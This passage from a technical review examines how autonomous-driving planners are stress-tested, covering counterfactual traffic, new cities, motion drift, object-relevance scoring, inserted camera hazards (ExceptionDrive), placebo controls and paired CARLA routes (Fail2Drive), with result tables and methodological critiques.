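A tester can also keep the road and change how other people drive. *CounterScene* (2026) does this for one road user at a time. It looks for the one whose behaviour keeps a recorded scene safe, then removes the gap or delay that road user left. A tester can also replace the behaviour of all the traffic. The usual simulated cars in nuPlan follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. They ignore cars in neighbouring lanes, even one that is trying to merge.

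In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced these cars with SMART, a model that learned to imitate recorded traffic, and tested 14 planners. Nearly all overall scores fell, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns, where the other cars now made room for them. Planners trained in closed loop did best. In the hardest lane-change scenes, however, every learned planner failed abruptly beyond a certain difficulty, while the rule-based planners still managed reasonable basic driving.

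*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested planners against eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 busy scenes. One planner had learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same model control all the cars. It scored 59 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of model, 45 among IDM cars and 37 among cars repeating their recorded movements. The paper concludes that self-play planners overfit to the opponents they train with, but overfitting probably explains only part of the drop. PDM-Closed, which has no training opponents, scored 29, 24 and 21 in the same three kinds of traffic, so the self-play traffic was probably easier for every planner.

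### New places and imperfect control

Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two more kinds of change in *Shift & Drift*: moving planners to new cities and disturbing the car's own motion. All five planners are privileged and run in nuPlan's simulator. The learned ones were trained on nuPlan's recordings from the United States and Singapore.

The new places came from drone recordings, in which parked vans don't hide road users from the camera. Canevaro and colleagues converted the recordings into 1,182 scenarios: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 101 from Berlin and 180 from San Francisco. These scenarios contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. In each one, the planner takes over one of the recorded cars for 15 seconds. The researchers discarded any scenario in which that car caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress when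 its recorded movements were replayed.

They also loosened the scoring. Under nuPlan's normal limits, the recorded human drivers scored only about 65, largely because they safely passed close to people or briefly left their lane. With the new limits they scored about 90. Some of the changes are large. For example, a car can now be up to 3 m outside the drivable area without a violation, up from 0.3 m. The planners' scores would probably have dropped even more under the old limits.

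Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the car's motion by adding errors to its acceleration and steering commands. "Jitter" is a new random error at every simulation step. "Drift" is an error that lasts for around half a second before fading, like the push of a crosswind. The table gives results for simulations in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The drift column shows results for the strongest setting.

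| Planner | How it works | nuPlan cities | New cities | New cities: no at-fault collision | New cities: progress | nuPlan cities with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89.3% | 83.3% | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89.3% | 50.2% | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 78.9% | 48.7% | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89.0% | 39.1% | 63.4 |
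| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86.0% | 36.2% | 42.7 |

Four of the planners are within 4 points of each other in nuPlan's cities. In the new cities, CaRL leads by more than 24 points. The collision and progress columns show that CaRL was no safer than PDM-Closed and hardly safer than PLUTO. It led because it kept making progress where the others stopped or crawled.

CaRL's advantage over PLUTO also depends on how the other traffic behaves. When IDM controlled the surrounding vehicles, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0, while CaRL's fell slightly to 70.3. This cut CaRL's lead from 36 points to 7. Much of PLUTO's apparent difficulty with new cities therefore came from cars that did not react to it.

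An overall average for "new places" also depends on how many scenarios each city supplies, and it hides large differences between cities. Diffusion Planner had a slightly higher average than PLUTO, but PLUTO beat it in Munich, Stuttgart, Berlin and San Francisco. PLUTO lost only in Sindelfingen (11.9 against 49.2), which supplied 41% of the scenarios. The benchmark cannot separate the effects of road layout, crowding and local driving habits, because all three change together from city to city.

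In the test with disturbed motion, drift harmed every planner more than jitter did, even though the formulas in *Shift & Drift* typically make the drift error only about half as large as the jitter at any given moment. Jitter is random, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but drift lasts and pushes the car off its path until the planner corrects it. In one example, Diffusion Planner gradually left its lane and crossed into oncoming traffic. Gao and colleagues provoked the same compounding error by rotating the car 4° at junctions.

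When Canevaro and colleagues combined the two changes, strong drift lowered all five planners' scores by a smaller proportion in the new cities than in nuPlan's. PLUTO, for example, lost 19% of its score in the new cities and 32% in nuPlan's. One likely reason is that many scenarios in the new cities already scored zero, so drift could not lower their scores further. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the two changes make each other worse.

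CaRL's training explains at least part of its success. It trained in closed loop, where it could learn from its own mistakes, and it was rewarded for progress, safety and comfort, the same things the score measures. Canevaro and colleagues say they could not separate these explanations. The comparison included only one reinforcement-learning planner, and the self-play results described above were weaker, so it is too early to say that reinforcement learning generalises better.

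Fang and colleagues tried another disturbance to the car's own state. They combined a 1 m position error, a 2° heading error and motion blur in the images, and UniAD's collision rate rose to 1.30%. Since all three changed at once, it is unclear which of them UniAD handles badly.

### Deciding which road users matter

An invariance test that removes a road user is valid only if that road user is irrelevant. One way to check is to ask people, as Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) did in *Causal Agents*. Five people watched each driving recording in Waymo's validation set and marked every road user who influenced the recorded car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if even one of the five marked it, because they preferred including too many to deleting one that mattered. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

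Roelofs and colleagues then deleted everyone else and ran three forecasting models on the scenes before and after. These models predict where the recorded car will go rather than drive it, but like a planner, they must also identify who matters. Each model makes six predictions, and the researchers measured the error of the best one. This error changed by less than 0.1 m in most scenes, but by more than 1 m in a few and by as much as 8 m in some. The average absolute change was 25–38% of the original error.

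It was important to measure the change in error regardless of direction. For one model, deleting the irrelevant road users made the forecast more accurate in 43% of scenes, so increases and decreases in error largely cancelled out in the ordinary average. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.13 m to 0.05 m, compared with 0.15 m when they deleted the relevant ones. Some of the effect of the full deletion may therefore come from the scene being unusually empty. They also found cases where the models seemed to infer the road's location from other cars, even though the models had a map.

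Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, raised two objections to this method. First, people miss indirect effects. If an elderly pedestrian makes someone else step aside into your path, you slow down because of a person you may never have noticed. Roelofs and colleagues had told their labellers not to trace such chains. Second, several people can matter together even if none of them matters alone. If two pedestrians are blocking a path, removing them makes a difference only if both are removed.

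Rahimi and colleagues avoided human judgement by simulating crowds of pedestrians, removing one person and running the simulation again to see what changed. Six forecasting models were nearly right about people who had no effect, with average errors of 0.02 to 0.05 m, but their errors were 0.33 to 0.72 m for people with a direct effect. The model examined most closely mainly underestimated the effect. On this evidence, models underreact to relevant people more often than they react to irrelevant ones. The simulated pedestrians followed simple rules, so the finding may not carry over to road traffic. It still gives testers a reason to remove one road user at a time and not to spend all their effort on invariance tests.

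### Measuring relevance with geometry

Labelling is slow, and a formula can score every object in every scene. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, use one to find objects that affect a planner's output but should not. It first estimates the object's relevance, ρ, from its position and movement:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and π is how much the object, or its predicted path, overlaps the strip of road the car is about to use. The urgency τ is close to 1 when a collision is moments away, and 0 when the car and the object are not on course to collide. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists.

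Guo and colleagues then measure the object's influence, I, by deleting it from the planner's internal list of objects and recording how far the plan moves. They divide this by the largest movement that any object in the scene causes, so I runs from 0 to 1. The reliance score is

PCR = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

where σ is how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets how much weight this variation gets. If ρ is 0.6 or more, the score becomes zero, which protects objects that are clearly relevant. A score above 0.5 marks the object as one the planner should not be relying on.

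Guo and colleagues applied the formula to simulated scenes in which a simple planner is designed to brake wrongly for mailboxes. The average mailbox has an influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06. Without the formula's last factor, its score is 0.84 × (1 − 0.06), or 0.79, so the method flags it. The average vehicle ahead or cutting in has almost as much influence (0.76), but its score is zero because its relevance is 0.78. The planner was wrong to rely on 95% of the objects the method flagged in these scenes, compared with 34% of those flagged by influence alone.

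They then tested SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, on 81 nuScenes frames. On average, relevant road users influenced its plan about 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046 on a relative scale). That comparison may overstate the problem, because it sets the highest of dozens of values against an average.

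Masking the flagged road users, so that the planner no longer used them, raised the L2 error only from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that displacement error does not reflect what a planner relies on. The result fits the blank-image experiments in the previous section, but it is weak evidence by itself. Because the masking barely moved the plan, any measure based on the plan's position would have changed little.

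*CADET* also warns that a repair that masks every object with low relevance will get a perfect score by construction if the test deletes those same objects and checks that the plan stays the same. The repair has already masked them, so the test removes nothing new. Guo and colleagues got exactly 1.00 for such a repair on all four of their simulated planners.

Two other tests replaced this one. The first deletes objects whose irrelevance is known from how the simulated scene was built, not from ρ. The second adds an irrelevant object that was absent when the method chose what to mask. On the second test, the planner scored 0.82 without repair, 0.97 with *CADET*'s masking and 0.99 with the repair that masks everything of low relevance. That last repair masked 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for *CADET*. A good stability score is therefore not very informative unless the tester also reports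 how much of the scene the planner can still use.

Geometry misses some things a person would notice. A child hidden behind a van isn't in the detector's list, so the formula gives the child no score. A police officer directing traffic from the roadside is even harder to handle, because the officer is standing still outside the car's path and π, τ and ρ are all 0. If the planner correctly stops at the officer's signal, the officer's influence is high and the formula flags the stop as a mistake. Masking the officer would then make the car drive on. A tester can use geometry to sort thousands of objects and ask people to check those with high influence and low relevance, which include both the mailboxes and the officers.

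### Checking that the planner could have succeeded

A response test is only fair if some response would have worked. For braking, this is simple to calculate. A car travelling at speed v that reacts after a delay t and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 m to stop if it reacts at once and 13.3 m if it takes half a second to react. If a pedestrian appears 7 m ahead, braking alone can't prevent a collision, and the car would hit the pedestrian at 4 m/s with no delay or 8.7 m/s with the delay. The planner could avoid the collision only by swerving, and even that may not be possible, because moving 2 m sideways in the 0.7 seconds available takes a sideways acceleration of about 8 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. If the collision is unavoidable, every planner will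 have the same collision rate, but the test could still be useful if it scored planners on impact speed.

A scenario is solvable if some feasible way of driving completes it without a crash or violation. Checking this in more complicated scenes requires a simulator. Testers who use CARLA can check in advance by having an expert program drive the route. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) instead checked after a failure, which suits automated searches that produce many crashes.

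In one study, researchers tested a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) at simulated junctions, with other cars that had learned a variety of driving styles. After each crash, they rewound the simulation by 2 seconds and reran it with up to 100 combinations of settings for how the planner braked and how wide an area it watched. If no combination avoided the crash, they handed the car to a separate policy that repeatedly chose whichever of 30 random actions had the lowest estimated risk of a collision. The other cars could respond to the new driving in each run.

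At one type of junction, 15,000 runs produced 235 crashes. New settings would have avoided 102 of them and the cautious policy another 53, but neither would have avoided the remaining 80. Some of those 80 were plainly not the planner's fault, such as when another car left its lane and drove straight at the planner's car. In one of the avoidable crashes, the planner braked for a car that had stopped on a bend, then lost track of it and accelerated into it. Watching a wider area would have prevented this, although Nishiyama and colleagues note that the same change could cause problems elsewhere.

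The method labels a crash unavoidable if these two attempts failed to avoid it, but a better driver might have succeeded. A crash labeled "avoidable" may not have been avoidable in practice, because the search can pick settings in hindsight to suit that particular crash, and no planner could have known at the time which of the 100 combinations to use.

The answer also depends on how far back the new run begins. If it begins just as the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 7 m ahead, a car travelling at 10 m/s cannot stop in time. If it begins two seconds earlier, the car can slow to 6 m/s as it approaches the van, and it then needs only 6 m to stop, including the half-second delay. Whether the planner failed depends on whether it should slow down for every van that could hide someone. The tester has to settle that before the test, because the slower approach would fail an invariance test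 with the same van and no pedestrian.

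## Inserting hazards into recorded camera scenes

After choosing a change and a correct response, the tester builds the scene. For an end-to-end planner, that means producing camera images in which the new object looks real and stands in the same place in every view. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) made 3,181 such edits to nuScenes recordings and found that seven planners drove into most of the hazards. It is harder to tell whether the planners failed because they ignored the hazards, since the paper leaves out several comparisons that would separate this explanation from others.

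### How ExceptionDrive builds its scenes

Luo and colleagues began with 21 tasks in six families: hazards that appear suddenly, blocked lanes, narrow gaps for steering round an obstacle, conflicts over signals or traffic rules, conflicts at junctions, and dangerous road surfaces. They grouped the tasks by the problem the hazard poses, not by type of object. For example, the car may have to stop for a vehicle that blocks the lane, give way to the same vehicle if it is crossing a junction, or steer round it if there is room. For each task, they specified which scenes were suitable, what to insert and where, which area the car had to avoid, and which responses were acceptable.

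Pairing each of the 21 tasks with each of 850 nuScenes scenes gave 17,850 pairs. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, checked the camera views for each pair and rejected pairs in which the hazard would break the task's rules, create an ambiguous situation or require large changes to the scene. This left 3,446 pairs, or 19%. For these, the VLM chose which views to edit and where to place the hazard relative to the car, then wrote separate instructions for each view. An image editor followed these instructions and was instructed to leave the road, lighting, weather and other traffic unchanged.

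A VLM then checked whether each hazard was correct, plausible, visible and consistent between cameras, whether the rest of the scene was preserved, and whether it was clear what the car had to avoid. People also inspected the low-scoring edits and a random sample of the accepted ones. The review removed 265 pairs and left 3,181. In a manual check of 168 approved pairs, 163 passed. If that sample is typical, about 95 pairs in the benchmark are faulty (95% confidence interval about 40 to 215). That is too few to explain failure rates near 80%, though people cannot easily judge from images whether a hazard is a metre out of place or too close for the car to stop.

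The results use 3,181 of the 12,440 pairs in the full collection. The other 9,259 are 265 rejected edits and 8,994 edits of combinations outside the screened set.

The last step is to mark a hazard region, a four-sided area of ground that the car must not enter. BEVFormer, a network that builds an overhead view of the scene from camera images, supplies the four corners. The region for a physical hazard is the ground that the hazard occupies or makes undrivable. For a red light or a right-of-way conflict, it is the part of the junction that the car must stay out of.

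### Scoring without a reference trajectory

An inserted hazard can make the usual L2 error meaningless. Suppose the driver continued straight at 8 m/s, and the tester adds a collapsed road surface 15 m ahead. A plan that copied the driver would have an error of zero and go into the hole. A plan that braked to a stop after 12 m would be safe, but its error at 3 seconds would be 12 m because the driver had travelled 24 m by then.

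After some edits, a planner can still be scored against the recorded path. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports L2 error for scenes in which only a vehicle's appearance was changed, but not for those in which a vehicle was inserted or made to cut in. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds aggressive drivers to nuScenes and discards any scene in which the car can no longer follow its recorded path safely. This guarantees that every remaining scene has a solution, but it also excludes every scene in which the car would have to leave the recorded path to stay safe. A planner that reproduced the recording would therefore pass all the remaining scenes.

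*ExceptionDrive* uses the hazard region in place of the recording. The planner runs once on the source images and once on the edited images, with the same route command and motion history. The researchers widen the edited plan to the full outline of the car, which gives the strip of ground that the car would cover. For pair i, let uᵢ be 1 if this strip overlaps the hazard region and 0 if it does not, let dᵢ be the shortest distance between the two, and let s be the required clearance. With N pairs, the first three metrics are:

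Unsafe Rate (UR) = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC) = (1/N) Σ (1 − uᵢ) × min(dᵢ / s, 1)

Hazard Proximity Response (HPR) = (1/N) Σ (1 − uᵢ) × s / (|dᵢ − s| + s)

The fourth compares the two plans with each other. If pᵢₜ is the position at waypoint t in the edited plan, qᵢₜ is the position at the same waypoint in the source plan, and the waypoints run from 0 to T, then:

Counterfactual Trajectory Shift (CTS) = (1/N) Σᵢ [1/(T + 1)] Σₜ |pᵢₜ − qᵢₜ|

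The table works through three cases with a required clearance of 1 m.

| Edited plan | UR | HCC | HPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the hazard region | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 0.5 m away | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Passes 2 m away | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average | 33% | 0.50 | 0.39 |

HPR is highest when the plan keeps exactly the required clearance, so the plan that passes too close scores better than the one that leaves plenty of room. A plan that stops 5 m before the hazard scores only 0.2. HPR can help identify overreaction, but it does not measure safety. Luo and colleagues rely mainly on UR and HCC.

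In UR and HCC, the hazard region stays fixed for the whole plan, so a car that waits for a pedestrian to cross and then drives on would still count as entering it.

### Results for seven planners

| Planner | UR | HCC | HPR | CTS | CTS along the road | CTS sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 18.6% | 1.57 m | 1.55 m | 0.24 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 2.20 m | 1.86 m | 0.70 m |
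| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 1.68 m | 1.61 m | 0.23 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 1.68 m | 1.47 m | 0.51 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 1.97 m | 1.67 m | 0.64 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 1.40 m | 1.34 m | 0.22 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 1.25 m | 1.19 m | 0.22 m |

Every planner entered the hazard region in more than 78% of pairs. ST-P3, a camera-based planner from 2022, did best, ahead of much newer VLAs. DrivoR did worst, despite its score of 93.7 on NAVSIMv1. Impromptu VLA changed its plans most but was not the safest. The planners' changes were mostly along the road, so they altered their speed more than their steering. CTS does not measure whether they slowed down or sped up.

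ST-P3's lead depends partly on how the researchers averaged the scores. The HCC formula weights every pair equally, but for the four planners with separate results for each family, the overall HCC matches the plain average of the six family scores. The about 115 signal and rule pairs therefore count as much, as a group, as the about 813 sudden-emergence pairs. Weighting each family by its size nearly erases the lead, with 20.1% for ST-P3 and 19.8% for Impromptu VLA.

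Scores also vary surprisingly little between families. AutoVLA's HCC is between 9.6% and 12.9% in all six, and Impromptu VLA's is between 17.9% and 20.3%. A planner that recognised hazards would probably handle a pedestrian, which is common in training data, better than a collapsed road. The similar scores suggest that much of the result comes from something other than hazard recognition, such as how far and how fast each planner usually plans to drive.

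### What else could explain the results

The most important missing figure is how often the source plan would have entered the hazard region. Suppose a planner is tested on 1,000 pairs, and in 850 of them its source plan runs through the place where the hazard will appear. After the edit, the planner avoids the hazard in 90 of those pairs and still hits it in 760. In the other 150 pairs, the source plan stays out of the region, but the edited plan enters it in 30. The UR is 79%, so the planner avoids the hazard in 21% of all pairs, but it does so in only 11% of the 850 pairs where the plan needed to change. Luo and colleagues could work out how often the source plans enter the region without running the planners again, because they already used those plans to calculate CTS.

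Slow or short plans can also look safe. None of the four metrics measures progress, so a planner that never moved would have a UR of 0% and an HCC of 100% as long as no hazard appeared within the required clearance. A short plan can end before it reaches a hazard. VAD plans 3 seconds ahead on nuScenes, while DrivoR plans 4 seconds ahead on NAVSIM. At a steady 8 m/s, those plans cover 24 m and 32 m, so only the longer one would hit a hazard 28 m away. The paper does not say whether all seven planners' plans were cut to the same length.

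The scores are some evidence that ST-P3 did not succeed only because its plans ended well short of the hazard. Dividing its HPR by the share of its plans that stayed out of the region gives an average score of 0.85 for those plans. If the required clearance were 1 m, a plan that ended 10 m before the hazard would score only 0.1, so few of ST-P3's successful plans could have ended that far away. But the paper does not give the required clearance, and the argument is weaker if the clearance is much larger than 1 m.

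Another possible cause is the motion history, which stays the same after the edit. The driver in the recording had no reason to brake, so the planner receives the speed and acceleration of a car on a clear road. The experiments with VAD's blank images and altered speed showed that this information can dominate a plan. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues measured something similar inside a single-camera planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). They ran 9,000 images through it, each with three route commands and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s. The history alone explained 24.0% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and the image alone 14.3%. Comparing a stopped car with a moving one probably makes the history look especially important, but a hazard test has the same conflict between the image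 and the car's recent motion.

Earlier camera frames could add to the problem. Planners such as VAD combine several frames, but *ExceptionDrive* leaves the historical information unchanged. A pedestrian might plausibly step out between two frames, but a hole in the road would normally have been visible in earlier frames. Zhan and colleagues avoided this mismatch by editing the past video that their planner received.

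Some of the hazards may have been impossible to avoid. Under the braking assumptions in the previous section, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 13.3 m to stop, and about a quarter of *ExceptionDrive*'s pairs involve something that emerges suddenly. The VLM screening took the available space into account, but the paper describes no check of whether the car could brake or steer in time. If 30% of the hazards were unavoidable, even a perfect planner would have a UR of 30%.

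The benchmark has 850 scenes, the same number as nuScenes' training and validation sets combined (700 and 150), so planners trained on nuScenes have probably seen most of the source scenes. They have probably also seen the human driver go straight through the spot where the hazard was later inserted. Reporting results for the 150 validation scenes separately would show whether this affects performance.

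DrivoR's result is especially hard to interpret. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planner learned from NAVSIM's recordings and uses four cameras, while nuScenes has six in different positions. Kirby and colleagues also tried training it to match the human trajectory stretched to cover more ground in the same time. This raised its PDM score on validation data from 90.0 to 90.6, but lowered its score from 39.4 to 37.8 on a small NAVSIMv2 set where it had to recover from disturbed starting positions. A planner trained this way might well be slower to stop for a hazard.

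The unfamiliar cameras are probably not the whole explanation. Kirby and colleagues also tested DrivoR without further training in HUGSIM, on scenes rebuilt from nuScenes and three other datasets, and report that it beat the three planners they compared it with. How *ExceptionDrive* adapted DrivoR to nuScenes could matter more, but the paper leaves those details to a supplement that the posted version does not include.

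### Hazards that look wrong to the planner

Editing errors can make a planner look better or worse than it is. A planner might brake for a strange patch of pixels and appear to recognise the hazard. It might also fail to detect a badly drawn pedestrian, so that a perception problem caused by the editing looks like a planning failure. Missed detections are the greater concern in *ExceptionDrive*, because most plans there entered the hazard region.

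Inserting objects is harder than removing them. On *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark for edited roadside traffic scenes, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of removals but only 76.7% of insertions, and the other editors had similar gaps. Removing a vehicle mainly requires filling in the background, whereas inserting one requires getting its lane, direction, size, lighting and contact with the ground right. Removals still need checking, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) used human ratings to choose its removal method.

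*ExceptionDrive* kept 92% of its insertions after review. It may have used a better editor than those in *TrafficImag*, selected easier scenes during screening, or judged the position of insertions less strictly.

An inserted object must meet the ground at the right point in the image because a camera-based planner can use that point to judge the object's distance. For a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the base of an object 20 m away appears 4.3° below the horizon. If the editor draws the object 1° too high, its base appears at the angle for an object 26 m away. The edited image could still look convincing, but the planner might place the hazard 6 m too far away.

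With several cameras, the hazard must also look consistent across views, since one near the edge of the front view may appear in a side view too. VAD and similar planners combine all the views into one overhead representation, where a hazard drawn at two different distances may produce two weak detections. *ExceptionDrive* relies on the wording of the editing instructions and the VLM's review for consistency, and it has no separate geometric check. A tester could add one by projecting a three-dimensional box for the hazard into every camera view and measuring how well it fits the edited object.

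The tester can also check what the planner detects. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) fed generated and real images of the same scenes to UniAD and compared its perception results. This check works for planners that output a list of detected objects, as VAD does. If VAD misses the inserted pedestrian but detects real ones at the same distance, the edit may have caused the miss.

In another *ExceptionDrive* experiment, a general-purpose VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose one of five driving strategies for each scene, such as slowing down or stopping. It picked an acceptable one in 51.9% of cases, and in 70.7% when another VLM first described the danger from the same images. These results suggest that the images contain enough information to identify many of the hazards. But some tasks have several acceptable strategies, so guessing would sometimes succeed, and choosing "slow down" is easier than planning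 a path at the right speed.

### Placebo edits and regenerated scenes

To separate the effect of a hazard from the effect of editing, a tester needs scenes that were processed the same way but contain no new hazard. One way to make such a scene is to regenerate the original without changing its content.

In March 2026, Zhan and colleagues inserted hazards into recorded camera scenes using CompoSIA, a video generator with separate controls for the position and movement of road users, their appearance, and the car's own motion. They tested Epona, an end-to-end planner that takes recent video as input, on real nuScenes scenes and four generated versions of them. The first version kept all three controls at their original values, and the others each changed one.

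| Scenes | Collision rate, average | Collision rate at 3 seconds | L2 error, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.35% | 0.76% | 1.42 m |
| Regenerated without changes | 0.59% | 1.32% | 1.65 m |
| Vehicle ahead given a new appearance | 0.75% | 1.64% | 2.19 m |
| Car's own motion changed | 1.19% | 2.64% | 2.32 m |
| Vehicle inserted ahead or made to cut in | 2.89% | 5.28% | (no valid reference) |

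Regenerating the scenes without changing their content raised the collision rate from 0.35% to 0.59%, and giving them a new appearance raised it to 0.75%. The new appearance therefore increased the rate by 27% relative to the regenerated scenes (the paper's table gives 127%, apparently because it shows the ratio and not the increase). Without the regenerated scenes for comparison, it would seem to have more than doubled the rate. Inserted and cutting-in vehicles raised the rate to almost five times that of the regenerated scenes, so loss of image quality cannot account for most of that increase.

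These effect sizes are not directly comparable because each edit suited a different set of clips. For example, the researchers could change the appearance of a vehicle ahead in 36.3% of the candidate clips and the car's own motion in 74.2%.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with another generator and four planners. VAD's average collision rate was 0.26% on real images, 0.37% on re-rendered ones and 7.05% in scenes with an aggressive driver. The rate with an aggressive driver was therefore 27 times the rate on real images but 19 times the rate on re-rendered ones. UniAD's rates in the same three conditions were 0.29%, 0.32% and 3.95%. Re-rendering ordinary scenes would not reveal whether the generator produces worse images when traffic behaves unusually, as it might. Xu and colleagues measured image quality and found almost no difference between the re-rendered and aggressive scenes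 (0.3471 and 0.3469), although the appearance of vehicles was slightly less consistent in the aggressive ones. *SafeMVDrive* (2025) also tests UniAD on a comparable group without dangerous events, called Origin.

A placebo edit goes further than regeneration by making a visible change that should not affect driving, using the same editing process as the hazard. Zhan and colleagues came close to this when they changed the appearance of the vehicle ahead. For *ExceptionDrive*, a tester could insert the same pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the road and facing a shop window. Gagvani and colleagues produced a similar edit by accident when their image editor placed a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. They listed it as a failed edit, but a deliberate set of such scenes would have made a useful control. In another failed edit, the editor added a stop sign but also warped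 the scene and deleted parked cars. A placebo can help to measure side effects like these.

The placebo should also change the image by about as much as the hazard does. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly image encoders, the networks that turn images into features for a planner, respond to different edits. They made 400 image pairs for each of four edits: removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding rain. Two people checked every edited image and rejected 1.82% of the first attempts. The features of DINOv2, a widely used encoder, changed by an average of 69% for the night and rain edits but only 30% for the vehicle and pedestrian edits. The features of Yang and colleagues' own encoder, which they trained for planning, changed less for night and rain (52%) than for the vehicle and pedestrian edits (74%).

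The DINOv2 result shows that a large internal response to an edited image is weak evidence that a planner has detected the hazard. Night and rain are not true placebos, though, since a driver may need to slow down for them, and a change in features does not always change the plan.

The tester can estimate the response to the hazard by subtracting the response to the placebo. If plans become 3 m shorter on average when a pedestrian appears in the road, and 2 m shorter when the same pedestrian appears on the pavement, only 1 m of the change is due to the pedestrian's position. The calculation should use distance along the road, with opposite signs for slowing down and speeding up. CTS is unsuitable because it treats both as positive.

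### Controls for an inserted-hazard test

The first three controls below need no new images, and testers could apply them to results they already have.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Check whether the source plan enters the hazard region | The planner was never heading for the hazard |
| Compare all plans over the same number of seconds and report progress in the source scene | The planner looks safe because its plans are short or slow |
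| Calculate whether braking or steering could have avoided the hazard | The failure was unavoidable |
| Report source scenes outside the planner's training data separately | The planner is repeating a route it learned in training |
| Edit the earlier frames too, and repeat the test with a slower motion history | The recorded history is pulling the plan forward |
| Regenerate the scene without changing its content | The planner is reacting to lower image quality |
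| Insert a similar object where it should not affect driving | The planner reacts to any visible edit |
| Project the hazard into every camera view | The hazard is in the wrong place or the views disagree |
| Compare the planner's detections of inserted and real objects | The edited hazard is unrecognisable to the planner |

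## Paired routes in a driving simulator

In *ExceptionDrive*, the planner's motion history came from a driver who never encountered the hazard. In a closed-loop simulator, this history comes from the planner's own driving, so reacting late affects the situation the planner faces next.

A simulator also avoids several problems with edited images. A hay bale in the road has an exact position, so every camera and the lidar show it in the same place, and a tester can add or remove it without changing anything else.

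### How Fail2Drive pairs its routes

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested seven learned planners on 200 CARLA routes, each about 219 m long. The routes form 100 pairs, and both routes in a pair have the same location, starting points and traffic settings. The source route contains a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road. The altered route adds something that standard CARLA scenarios lack, such as a crocodile crossing the street. A planner's generalisation gap is the difference between its results on the source and altered routes.

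Pairing each altered route with a source route in the same place helps separate failures to generalise from trouble with the road itself. If the altered routes were on narrow country lanes and the source routes on wide streets, a planner that drives badly on narrow lanes would seem to have trouble with the crocodiles added to the altered routes.

The gap still measures different things depending on the source route. A route with a car parked at an odd angle is paired with one where the car is parked normally, so the gap reflects the unusual position. But the source for a completely blocked road has no obstacle, so that gap includes the difficulty of having to stop, which might be a problem even with a familiar obstacle.

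The benchmark has 17 classes of altered scenario. Its rules ban training on these scenarios or their new objects, but allow pretraining on real driving data and internet data. Scoring uses CARLA's Driving Score (DS), the Success Rate (SR) and their harmonic mean (HM):

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that uses one front camera, has a Driving Score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the altered routes. The harmonic mean of the two is 62.2. This mean is zero for any planner that passes no routes, even one with a Driving Score of 60.

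### Results, and the problem with relative drops

The table gives success rates averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Planner | Input | Source routes | Altered routes | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ (TF++) | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
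| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
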